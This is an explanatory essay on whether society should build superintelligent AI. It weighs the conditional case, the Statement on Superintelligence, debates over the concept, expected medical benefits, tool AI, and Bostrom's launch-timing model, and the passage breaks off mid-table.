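# Should Society Build Superintelligent AI? The Conditional Case and Its Objections

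## What superintelligence is and what the question asks

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. No such system exists yet, though several of the largest AI companies are trying to build one. Computer scientists, philosophers, politicians and religious leaders disagree about whether they should. Many people who want the technology hold the conditional case, which is that society should build it if the benefits are real, the risk of catastrophe is low enough, the methods are ethical, and the people affected get a say in the decision and a share of the benefits. Some critics think ordinary regulation is enough, while others think no condition could make the project acceptable.

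### Superintelligence, AGI and the systems of 2026

The definition compares a machine with all humans, so the standard in each field is the best specialist rather than the average person. It also covers essentially all cognitive tasks, which excludes machines with a single superhuman skill, such as a chess program that beats every grandmaster. The definition concerns only ability and leaves open what goals a system would pursue. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour fit what people intend or value, and a superintelligent system could be well or badly aligned.

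Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a lower bar than superintelligence, is AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. People usually treat it as the step before superintelligence, but they define it very differently. OpenAI's charter describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, from Notes from the Circus, compares that definition with OpenAI's 2023 agreement with Microsoft, under which AGI reportedly arrived only when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. A working definition on the blog Astral Codex Ten is the ability to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. According to Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford, has at times argued that something like AGI may already be here.

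AI developers openly aim beyond AGI. In November 2026 Meta's chief AI officer wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving" and predicted that AI could soon contribute more to progress in nearly every field than the best humans, as Common Dreams reported in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. The most striking evidence comes from mathematics. An internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he believed he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, working with the company's model Claude. A large and growing share of programmers now supervise AI agents instead of writing code, as Singal notes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*. But the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who expects superintelligence,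 wrote in October 2026 that AI is still in a "spiky" phase, better than humans at many things and worse at others.

### The conditional case as an argument

Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. A successful superintelligence would bring great benefits that nothing else would bring.
2. Developers and governments can hold the risk of catastrophe to an acceptable level.
3. Developers can build it by morally permissible means.
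4. The people affected can share in the decision and in the gains.

Therefore society should build superintelligence once the conditions on risk, means and sharing actually hold.

Under the premises, the conditions can be met, but the conclusion supports building superintelligence only once they have been met. Someone could therefore accept all four premises and still oppose building it today, because nobody has yet met the conditions. If one of the conditions turns out to be impossible to meet, the conditional case would in practice mean never building superintelligence, whatever its supporters intended.

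"Build if the conditions hold" makes the conditions sufficient, so meeting them settles the matter in favour of building. "Build only if the conditions hold" makes them necessary, so an unmet condition blocks the project, but meeting them all does not commit anyone to building. A landlord who considers only applicants with references, for example, has not promised the flat to everyone who has them. The full conditional case includes both claims. Much public discussion of conditions includes only the second, and people who agree on it can still disagree completely about whether to build once the conditions are met.

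The conditional case also has to show that society should build superintelligence, not only that it may. Low risk, decent methods and public consent remove objections, so they establish only permission. Similarly, an operation can be safe, ethical and agreed to by a patient who does not need it. The premise about benefits has to provide the reason to build, and it can do so only by showing that superintelligence would be better than the alternatives. If tool AI (capable AI that developers keep narrow or without autonomy) would deliver most of the same cures and discoveries, society may be permitted to build superintelligence and still have no strong reason to.

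Finally, the conditions could be strict requirements or factors to weigh. Suppose a society sets its limit at a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, the best estimate is 2 in 1,000, and both the expected benefits and public support are enormous. If the conditions are strict, the answer is no. Weighing them might lead to a yes, because the benefits and support could make up for the extra risk. Strict conditions stop a developer from offering promised cures as a substitute for public consent, but they need a threshold, and any threshold looks arbitrary when examined closely. For risk, the most natural approach is probably a mixed one, in which society weighs benefits and downsides to choose the limit and then treats it as binding. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz comes close to this in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. He wants the risk of everyone dying to be very low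 but not zero, because nobody can strictly prove a superintelligence safe and not building it also has large downsides.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

Mowshowitz was explaining why he had signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, the best-known conditional text. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, released it in October 2025. The thirty-word statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports it. This is a conditional prohibition, a ban to be lifted once stated conditions are met.

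The phrase "not lifted before" means "only if", so the text doesn't commit signatories to building superintelligence once scientists and the public are satisfied. This helps explain how such different people could sign it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a repost of the Institute's launch release, lists the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a papal adviser on AI, evangelical leaders, and Prince Harry and Meghan. Mowshowitz counted 32,214 signatures in an early tally. The latest published count is 71,390, including 5,000 collected by the campaign group Ekō through the same petition.

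The signatories hold very different views on superintelligence. Bengio wrote about how to "safely advance toward superintelligence". The computer scientist Stuart Russell said the proposal only required adequate safety measures and was not a ban "in the usual sense". The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called creating superintelligent machines immoral and "completely unnecessary".

In March 2023, the Institute had instead asked all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed that letter, including Elon Musk, as TAG24 recalled in *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*. The pause would have stopped work already under way, with no test for when it could resume. The 2025 text sets a test instead of an end date and does not restrict ordinary AI.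 In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but did not ask for any policy. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed that statement.

Mowshowitz argued that people who think superintelligence is far off should expect the Statement to have no practical effect for years. That point was fair in October 2025 but is weaker now that a Meta executive says superintelligence is arriving, because the next large training run might be the one that produces it. The policy writer Dean Ball criticized the conditional wording because he could not see how existing research would proceed under a ban that lasts until someone proves safety. He said he would have kept quiet if the text had simply said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former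 OpenAI researcher, who had assumed the condition was a concession to people like Ball. But Ball's complaint has some logic, because people can sign a flat "never" as a moral declaration, whereas a condition needs somebody to test whether it has been met and enforce the result.

The Statement covers less than the numbered argument. Its condition of scientific consensus corresponds to the premise about risk. Its condition of public buy-in, meaning informed support from the people who would bear the consequences, corresponds to half of the premise about sharing. It does not address ethical methods or who gets the gains. In March 2026, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* repeated both conditions among 34 principles that also cover corporate liability and the concentration of power (The News International, *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 2026).

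### Four answers on one scale

The main positions differ in how much anyone has to show before building begins.

| Answer | What happens meanwhile | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | Development continues under ordinary regulation | Strong evidence of danger |
| Build under conditions | Development continues while safeguards keep up | A safeguard fails |
| Not yet | Nobody may build superintelligence | Someone meets the conditions |
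| Never | Nobody may build superintelligence | Nothing |

Few writers on AI policy defend the first answer in its pure form. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to a proposed treaty banning superintelligence, comes close to it. The essay supports government standards and testing like those for aviation and nuclear power, and warns that hampering AI could deprive humanity of its best tools against pandemics and asteroids. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, would build under conditions. In a September 2026 passage quoted in Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, he proposed slowing the improvement of AI models so that risk prevention can keep up. The Statement takes the "not yet" position.

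Amodei and the Statement's supporters could agree on every condition and still disagree about what to do until the conditions are met. Amodei would keep building, but more slowly, while the Statement would prohibit anyone from building superintelligence in the meantime.

Several signatories of the "not yet" text really hold "never", or something close to it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, like Moore, calls superintelligence completely unnecessary, which is a denial of the premise about benefits. The actor Stephen Fry says it would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control. If that is right, no scientific consensus on control could ever form, and the ban Fry signed would be permanent. (Senator Bernie Sanders has taken the idea of a ban into legislation.)

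Some critics reject the scale altogether. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* objects more to the AI industry setting the terms of the debate than to anyone's estimate of the danger.

### Is the word too vague to decide anything?

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, has for years made a more exact objection to those terms. He laid it out in an essay that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022) published in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* Pinker argued that definitions of general intelligence are either circular ("smarter than humans in every way" leaves "smarter" unexplained) or mystical, describing a power to solve any problem. He suggested that if "intelligence" means anything definite, it means using information to reach some goal in a particular setting. Goals, he argued, come from outside the system, and a basketball strategy that is clever for winning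 a game is stupid for losing one on purpose. He concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that engineers will produce better and better gadgets rather than one general power that keeps growing.

Pinker later added an analogy in a reply included in Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* He argued that anyone can define "superpower" as flight, X-ray vision and super-strength combined, and would recognise Superman on sight, but it does not follow that a single physiology produces all these powers, or that athletes could gain them by taking more steroids.

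Aaronson answered that a concept is coherent if people could recognise an instance of it, and that whether physics and engineering permit an instance is a separate question. His example was an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would say, a thousand times faster, along with thousands of similar copies of other great minds. Most people would call that superintelligent, so the open question is one of engineering. Pinker replied that Einstein was naive about world politics, that a constant speed-up barely helps when the space of possible theories grows exponentially, and that faster thinking does not make experiments run faster. Aaronson answered the point about exponential search by saying that the imagined machine already has Einstein's talent for finding short cuts. The point about experiments seems right to the extent that scientists who think a thousand times faster would not make science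 a thousand times faster. But it is a claim about how much such a machine could achieve, and making it requires understanding well enough what the machine is.

The dispute revived in September 2026, when Pinker (2026) declined a public debate and restated his case in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. Alexander replied in October by citing a 2017 spoof paper in which Ben Garfinkel and colleagues argued that machines can never be larger than humans, because "large" might mean tall, wide or heavy. Yet a cruise ship is clearly bigger than a person. Words like "big" and "smart" are ambiguous only in close cases, and superintelligence is by definition an extreme case.

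Alexander also notes that models that are better at translation tend to be better at sonnets and forecasting, and he cites work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI benchmark scores. This evidence is weaker than his cruise ship example. Pinker had already observed that cars with more powerful engines tend to have better sound systems, though no single quantity makes a car a supercar. Skills that improve together also need not all surpass the best human. For that, Alexander relies on continued improvement and the lack of any good reason to expect a plateau just short of human level. Recent history favours him, since larger models did shed GPT-3's blunders, which Pinker had doubted in 2022.

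The definition does not need a single quantity. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (December 2026) objects that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts, with equal steps along one line. That may well be true, but the definition only compares performance within each task, so it does not require adding chess to diplomacy. Let *s*(*A*, *t*) be how well system *A* performs task *t*. Then *A* is superintelligent if, for essentially every task *t*, *s*(*A*, *t*) is far above *s*(*h*, *t*) for every human *h*. Pinker continues his side of the argument in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire of the exchange, Robbins (2026) puts the question "Smarter at what?" to Alexander. The answer is nearly everything people do with their minds.

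So the question is clear enough to ask, but a rule is harder to write, because a prohibition has to work in the close cases where Alexander admits that words fail. Even the Statement's sponsor has been inconsistent. The Statement refers to "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while Hardin refers to "most", a threshold AI could cross years earlier. The Institute's president, Max Tegmark, pointed out that people rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour rules are far easier to implement, and he has a point, since an inspector can check a worker's age. Mowshowitz reads the Statement as forbidding any step with a substantial chance of directly bringing superintelligence about. On that reading, regulators would have to estimate a system's abilities before its training is finished.

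## What benefits are expected, and whether only superintelligence could bring them

The conditional case depends on superintelligence bringing great benefits that nothing else would bring. Supporters usually argue only that it would bring great benefits, and even that argument can be vague. An essay in the magazine Arena criticizes people who warn about AI for mentioning its benefits only in stock phrases such as "curing disease", but praises one exception, Dario Amodei's long and detailed forecast from October 2024.

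### The promised benefits

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei describes "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, can work alone on a task for weeks, and runs in millions of copies that each think 10 to 100 times faster than a person. Superintelligence has to be slightly more capable than this, so if Amodei is right, many of the benefits people expect from it might arrive a little before it does.

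Amodei's case for faster medicine begins with his estimate that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. These discoveries are usually new ways to measure living things or intervene in them, such as CRISPR gene editing and mRNA vaccines. He thinks more talent would speed them up, because the same few researchers keep making them and because they often come years after they become possible. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Many of the discoveries also don't depend on each other, so AI could work on them at the same time. If AI made them ten times as often, five to ten years would bring 50 to 100 years of progress, which Amodei calls the "compressed 21st century".

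For this to work, AI would have to do a biologist's whole job, which includes choosing experiments, directing lab robots or human assistants, and inventing new methods. Amodei stresses that he does not mean software that only analyses data. He also doubts that AI could fit a century of progress into a single year, because some discoveries build on earlier ones and experiments take time. These are his guesses about what the compressed century would include:

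| Problem | What Amodei expects | What might hold out |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections | Disease in places too poor to get the treatments |
| Cancer | Deaths and new cases down by 95% or more | Rare, difficult cancers |
| Genetic disease | Prevention by embryo screening, cures by better gene editing | Conditions that affect cells throughout the body |
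| Alzheimer's disease | Prevention, perhaps by simple means | Damage that patients already have |
| Mental illness | Cures for most conditions | Conditions tied to brain structure, such as psychopathy |
| Ageing | A lifespan of about 150 years | Ageing itself, until researchers can measure it reliably |

Amodei admits that the list follows no rigorous method, and two of the guesses go further than the trends he cites for them. Cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that pace, they would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, and a 95% fall would take almost 150 years. AI would therefore have to improve on the trend as well as speed it up. Amodei also notes that life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century, and calls another doubling "on trend". But much of that rise came from preventing deaths in childhood, as he acknowledges, and slowing ageing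 is a different problem. His better evidence is that existing drugs extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50%.

The second large expected benefit is abundance. In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei expects extremely fast economic growth if AI can do most cognitive tasks far better than people. Science, technology and the running of businesses would all speed up, and AI would help to build better AI. In *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (Business & Finance, 2026), Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, expects cheap expert-level medical diagnosis, teaching that adapts to each pupil, and enough low-cost clean energy to meet rising demand.

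Supporters also expect protection from disasters. Persuasion's essay against a ban on superintelligence argues that an AI able to design a deadly virus could also design the vaccine, or even one vaccine against every such virus. It makes a similar case for climate change and for collapsing supply chains and power grids. Some of this protection should count for less because AI is also a source of the danger. A vaccine against a virus designed with AI only returns people to where they would have been without either. Protection against natural pandemics and asteroids is a real gain, though it also requires factories, telescopes and rockets.

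### The limits that optimists accept

Amodei rejects the idea that a very intelligent machine could transform the world in days. He lists five things that limit what intelligence can do:

- Cells, animals and hardware work at their own speed, so many experiments take a fixed amount of time.
- Some fields lack data. Particle physicists have plenty of clever theories but too few results from accelerators to choose between them.
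- Some systems are chaotic, and even a vastly better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- Laws, habits and governments restrict what anyone can do.
- Physical laws set absolute limits.

Amodei expects AI to find ways around some of these limits over time, for example by developing laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals. In the forum thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one commenter argues that he still assumes too many physical limits.

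Clinical trials are the hardest limit for medicine. Amodei blames much of their slowness on weak drugs. The average cancer drug extends life by only a few months, and researchers need large trials to detect such a small effect. The number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many. Regulators also move faster when a treatment clearly works, as when they approved the mRNA COVID vaccines in nine months. Amodei therefore thinks a good drug could get through trials and approval in about a year.

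In his 2026 essay, Amodei estimates that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or its European counterpart, and he warns that AI will "jam or overload" the system unless governments reform it. At that pace, a drug that AI discovers in year three would reach patients in year ten or eleven. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence would let AI simulations replace some tests of toxicity and dosage. So far the trend is in the wrong direction. IQVIA (2026), a company that analyses health data, found that drug development now takes as long as it has at any point in the past decade.

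The compressed century forecast therefore depends on regulators as much as on AI. Benefits outside medicine depend even more on what people and institutions do. Amodei is less confident that AI can end poverty than that it can invent cures, because corruption and weak institutions hinder economic development. He sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour peace or democracy, since it can help both sides of a conflict and makes propaganda and surveillance easier.

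### What AI has delivered by late 2026

The best results so far are in mathematics, such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematics is also the field where Amodei's limits matter least, because a proof needs no cells, patients or regulators, and a computer can check it. The results show that at least some famous problems remained unsolved for lack of intelligence, which machines can now supply. They are much weaker evidence about fields where someone has to run an experiment and wait.

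Medicine is a better test of that. New drugs go through three phases of human trials. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and Phase 3 tests it on many more patients. Heffernan's *AI is finding drugs faster* compiles several counts of how AI-discovered drugs are doing, including an analysis in *Cancer Treatment Reviews* and others from the consultancies Boston Consulting Group and Oliver Wyman. IQVIA adds a figure for small and young drug companies.

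| Count | Success in Phase 1 | Success in Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All drugs, industry average | 52% | 29% |
| AI-enabled drugs, *Cancer Treatment Reviews* | 77.8% | 19.5% |
| AI-discovered drugs, Boston Consulting Group | 80–90% | About 40% |
| AI-enabled programmes, Oliver Wyman | Not given | 45% |
| AI-enabled programmes at emerging companies, IQVIA | 75% | Not given |

AI-discovered drugs clearly do better in Phase 1, but a drug has to pass both Phase 1 and Phase 2 to be of any use. Multiplying the two success rates gives the share of drugs that pass both. That share is about 15% for the industry average (0.52 × 0.29), about 15% on the *Cancer Treatment Reviews* figures (0.778 × 0.195), and about 34% on the Boston Consulting Group's figures. On these estimates, AI has either made no difference to the odds or more than doubled them, and the samples are too small to tell which. Oliver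 Wyman's figure covers only 46 programmes, about half of them still running, and only five of the 129 drugs in the *Cancer Treatment Reviews* analysis had reached Phase 3.

The review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* suggests that AI helps in Phase 1 but not in Phase 2 because it is good at designing well-behaved molecules, but not yet at identifying which biological targets matter. A molecule can be safe and hit its target perfectly, and still do nothing for the patient if the target has little to do with the disease. Another review, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, reports a different explanation from Bender and colleagues, who note that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. If so, some of the success in Phase 1 comes from choosing easier projects.

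The most promising case is rentosertib, a drug for a lung-scarring disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to find both the target and the molecule. According to Heffernan, this took about 18 months, while Insilico's figure for traditional methods is two and a half to four years. *Redefining drug discovery* describes the Phase 2 trial that followed, which covered 71 patients at 21 sites in China. Over 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98.4 ml of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20.3 ml. This is encouraging, but the trial was small and lung capacity was not its main measure. The Phase 3 trial began recruiting in September 2026 and should produce its main results in October 2029, a wait of about three years, which is longer than the year or two AI saved at the start.

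Other results are mixed. In September 2026 the FDA (2026) approved lirafugratinib, a drug for a rare bile duct cancer that came from a platform combining machine learning with laboratory work, though it is hard to know how much the AI contributed. Recursion, another AI drug company, dropped two drugs in 2025 after disappointing Phase 2 data. BioSpace's *Summit’s rejection, Isomorphic’s record $5B raise, obesity and Alzheimer’s in the spotlight* reports that Isomorphic Labs has raised at least $7.7 billion without putting a drug into human trials. The funding reflects investors' hopes and is not yet evidence of benefit to patients.

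AI might also help by predicting which trials will fail. Drug companies spend about $140 billion a year on human trials, and regulators approve only about 12% of candidates, according to an Emirates 24|7 report, *Can AI predict drug trial failures before they happen?* The start-up BioinvestGPT simulates trials on virtual patients. It shared several forecasts with the news agency Reuters before the results came out, and has been right five times out of six. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 11% of the time, so this is weak evidence. But if such forecasts hold up, they would help with human trials, the step where AI has so far made the least difference.

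These results don't directly test Amodei's forecast, which is about AI that does the whole job. Specialised software helped design the drugs, but people chose most of the projects and ran the trials. The disappointing Phase 2 record therefore doesn't refute his forecast, and the successes don't show that anyone needs superintelligence. His favourite example of AI in biology, AlphaFold, is by his own account a narrow tool. It predicts the shapes of proteins and won its creators a Nobel Prize.

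### Problems that intelligence may not solve

*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a paper hosted by Stellenbosch University, raises a more basic doubt. It argues that lack of intelligence often isn't what keeps the world's largest problems unsolved. Problems such as climate change and poverty persist partly because solving them requires huge numbers of people to stop acting in their short-term interest. A machine could solve them only by finding a plan that works, that everyone finds morally acceptable, and that people can carry out with limited time and money. Such a plan may not exist. The paper concludes that the hoped-for benefits don't justify taking substantial risks to build superintelligence, such as worsening climate change in the meantime.

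The paper also poses a dilemma. A machine with every possible kind of intelligence might solve any solvable problem, but nobody knows how to build one, and it might need so much computing power and time that its answers would come too late. A more limited machine is more realistic, but might lack the ability a particular problem requires. This part of the argument is weaker now, because it relies on the surprising mistakes that AI systems made up to 2024, and AI has since solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. The point about agreement does not depend on how good AI is, so progress in mathematics does not weaken it.

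The best reply is that the objection applies to some problems more than others. Alzheimer's disease remains uncured because we lack knowledge, since hardly anyone benefits from the disease or refuses on principle to let others cure it. Amodei also points out that medicines have an unusually good record of reaching people once they exist, even if approval is slow. The paper's objection therefore does little to weaken the case for the largest benefits on his list.

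New technology can help even where the problem is getting people to cooperate, because it can lower the cost of cooperating. Suppose 100 countries can each cut emissions at a cost of 20, and each country's cut is worth 1 to every country, including itself. Each cut brings the world benefits of 100 for a cost of 20, so everyone gains if all countries make one. But a country that pays 20 gets back only 1 from its own cut, so it waits for the others. In general, a cut that costs *c* and gives each of *n* countries a benefit *b* is good for the world whenever *c* < *nb*, but a selfish country makes it only when *c* < *b*. If AI developed clean energy that lowered the cost from 20 to 0.5, each country would gain by cutting emissions whatever the others did, and they would no longer need an agreement. The paper concedes that AI might find such a cheap solution, but stresses a significant chance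 that it won't.

This reply has limits, because some problems persist because somebody gains from them. A corrupt official who lives on bribes does not want a better anti-corruption plan, and two countries fighting over the same land can both use AI to fight better. Amodei also mentions people who distrust treatments that work. He hopes that AI will help here too, since good decisions helped some countries escape poverty and helped health workers eradicate diseases. That seems reasonable, but AI's role would then be to give good advice, and people already ignore a lot of good advice. The sceptics are right about peace, corruption and the sharing of wealth, but mostly wrong about disease.

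### Whether tools would be enough

Even if the benefits are as large as Amodei hopes, only the extra benefit over tool AI is a reason to build superintelligence. If superintelligence would be worth 100 on some scale and tool AI would be worth 80, the extra benefit is 20, which must be enough to justify all the extra risk. Supporters who count the full 100 are including cures that tool AI could also have provided.

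In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) makes the fullest case for the alternative. He describes dangerous AI as a combination of three properties: autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (doing each task well). People can manage a system that is strong in one or two of these. A protein-folding program can safely be brilliant because it does only one thing, and a general assistant can be useful while a person checks its work. Aguirre would forbid systems that combine all three at or above the level of the best humans. He thinks tools could still transform medicine, science and education, and says AGI is not necessary for any of the beneficial technologies people hope it will create.

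Aguirre would enforce this with hard limits on the computing power that companies use to train and run AI. Developers of systems with all three properties would be strictly liable for any harm, while makers of more limited systems would get legal protection. He leaves open the possibility of building more powerful and independent AI later, once people understand it and can govern it, and he expects tools to help with both. In practice this is close to the "not yet" answer, with a plan for the wait.

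Suleyman's article in Business & Finance proposes a similar idea under a more ambitious name. His "humanist superintelligence" would be specific to a domain, such as medicine or energy, and would stay under human control permanently. He wants to avoid any system with total autonomy or the power to improve itself endlessly. But a system that is superhuman only in medicine isn't superintelligent in the usual sense, so Suleyman is mostly proposing tool AI. His list of uses, however, runs from personal companions to carbon removal. A single system that did all of that would be general, and the company that built it would have to rely on keeping it under control. Suleyman admits that nobody yet has "reassuring answers" about how to do this.

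One reply is that tools would be slower than a superintelligence, since a person has to approve each step. How much slower depends on how much of a project's time goes to human decisions. A hypothetical ten-year drug project spends five years on experiments and trials, three on analysis and design, and two on human decisions. A tool that does the analysis and design 100 times faster would shorten the project to about seven years. A superintelligence that also makes the decisions 100 times faster would shorten it to about five, since neither system can do much to speed up the experiments and trials.

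Amodei would answer that the gain comes from doing many more projects at once. This is the strongest argument against relying on tools. Millions of copies of an AI scientist could pursue millions of ideas, while tools need trained people to direct them, and the number of biologists is limited. But every extra trial needs its own patients, so the advantage is greatest in early research and smallest in the late stages, where most of the money goes. If tools would eventually produce the same cures, the extra benefit of superintelligence is getting them sooner. That could still save a great many people who would otherwise die waiting.

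Others argue that tools would be weaker as well as slower. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* supplies this argument, although its purpose is to criticise superintelligence. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, it argues that greater intelligence requires greater autonomy, because a system that solves problems humans can't has to set its own goals, look for information and make plans. AlphaFold is a clear counterexample, since it never chose its own goals and still solved a problem that had defeated people for decades. But people had already stated that problem precisely, and in much of science, finding the right question is most of the work. The record in Phase 2 trials fits this worry, because choosing the right biological target is an open-ended problem that tools have not clearly helped with. The record also fits a simpler explanation, that researchers lack good data on human disease.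 In that case, a more autonomous AI would have the same trouble until someone collected the data.

Finally, AI systems built as tools might not remain tools. A company whose AI waits for human approval will lose business to one whose AI doesn't, and each small step towards autonomy will look harmless and save money. Aguirre's own account of the industry supports this. He describes companies trying to capture a share of the world's $100 trillion annual output by replacing workers, and notes that they informally named 2025 the "year of the agent". He wants legal limits because he doesn't expect companies to stop by themselves.

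Drift is a serious problem for tool AI, but it doesn't favour the conditional case, which also needs governments to hold companies back. Governments would have to stop companies from building superintelligence until it is safe enough, and a government that can't make companies keep a person in charge of their tools is unlikely to manage that.

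## Weighing the gains against the chance of extinction

Even if superintelligence would bring cures that tools could not, society has to decide how much danger those cures are worth. The philosopher Nick Bostrom spent much of his career warning about human extinction, including from AI. But in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that people alive today might live longer on average if developers launched superintelligence fairly soon, even with a high catastrophe probability (the chance that the launch kills everyone, often written P(doom)).

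### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass. Without the operation, the patient has a small chance of dying each day, which adds up over the months. The operation might kill the patient at once or give them many more years in better health. Opponents of superintelligence often compare building it to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks this comparison is wrong because a person who refuses to play roulette is safe, while people who refuse to build superintelligence will still die of something else, as about 170,000 people do every day.

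Bostrom's simplest model has only two options, launching now and never launching. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing, so that everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone immediately, launching raises life expectancy when

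(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

If superintelligence added only 20 years, giving people 60 instead of 40, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, it would be about 67%.

The 97% figure therefore depends on an enormous gain in lifespan. If people lived to about 150, as Amodei guesses, the average person would have roughly 120 years left, and the break-even risk would be 67%. The model also leaves out the option of launching later, which is what most supporters of a pause want.

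### The best time to launch

A patient can postpone an operation until surgeons get better at it, but might die while waiting. Bostrom's timing model applies the same reasoning to superintelligence, using four quantities:

- *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch. An average of 40 remaining years gives 1/40, or 2.5%.
- *m*₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, which is 1/1,400.
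- *p*₀ is the catastrophe probability if the launch happens today.
- *r* is the rate at which safety research lowers that probability. A launch after *t* years has a catastrophe probability of *p* = *p*₀e^(−*rt*). If the risk falls by 10% a year, *r* = −ln(0.9) ≈ 0.105.

A person's chance of still being alive after *t* years is e^(−*m*₀*t*). Their expected remaining life is the time they can expect to live before the launch, plus the 1,400 years they get if they reach the launch and it succeeds:

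*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*)(1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁

Setting the derivative of *E*(*t*) to zero gives the best launch time. The result is easier to understand as a balance between the gains and losses from waiting a little longer. Waiting reduces the catastrophe probability at a rate of *rp*. But people die at a rate of *m*₀ while they wait, and a share 1 − *p* of them would have survived the launch and lived for centuries. A tiny term, *m*₁, represents the value of ordinary life during the wait. The gains and losses balance when

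*rp* + *m*₁ = *m*₀(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

This is the risk at which to launch. The time it takes to get there is

*T* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

and if the answer is zero or less, the best time is now.

If the risk falls by 10% a year, the launch threshold is about 19%. A starting risk of 20% falls to that level in about 8 months, and one of 50% in about 9.4 years. The starting risk changes how long people should wait, but not how much risk they should accept at launch.

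In the model, a very dangerous launch can also give a longer expected life than a nearly safe one. If the risk of extinction starts at 50%, launching today gives an expected 700 years of life. Waiting 30 years would cut the risk to about 2%, but expected life would fall to about 670 years, because more than half of the people alive today would have died. Waiting 9.4 years gives about 910 years, longer than either.

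The wait also depends on the pace of safety research, and is longest when progress is fairly slow but still fast enough to be worth waiting for. From a starting risk of 50%, Bostrom's model gives no wait if the risk falls by 1% a year, since waiting achieves so little. It gives 3.9 years if the risk falls by half each year and 1.7 years if it falls by 90%, because the danger soon becomes small.

Bostrom's model assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which gives the right average remaining life but far too many deaths in the next few years. This makes waiting look much more harmful than it is. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8% of the world's population. Using 0.8% in the formula lowers the launch threshold from 19% to about 6%. The threshold would rise again as today's population aged, reaching about 8% if their death rate had risen to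 1% by the time of the launch. The wait would then be almost 9 years from a starting risk of 20%, instead of 8 months, and about 17 years from a starting risk of 50%. The argument for a quick launch is therefore weaker than Bostrom's numbers suggest, even if only people alive today count.

### How other assumptions change the wait

Bostrom adds several complications one at a time. The waiting times in this table come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, with risk falling by 10% a year. The break-even risks follow from the same assumptions when the only options are to build superintelligence now or never build it.

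| Assumptions | Break-even risk | Wait from 20% risk | Wait from 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
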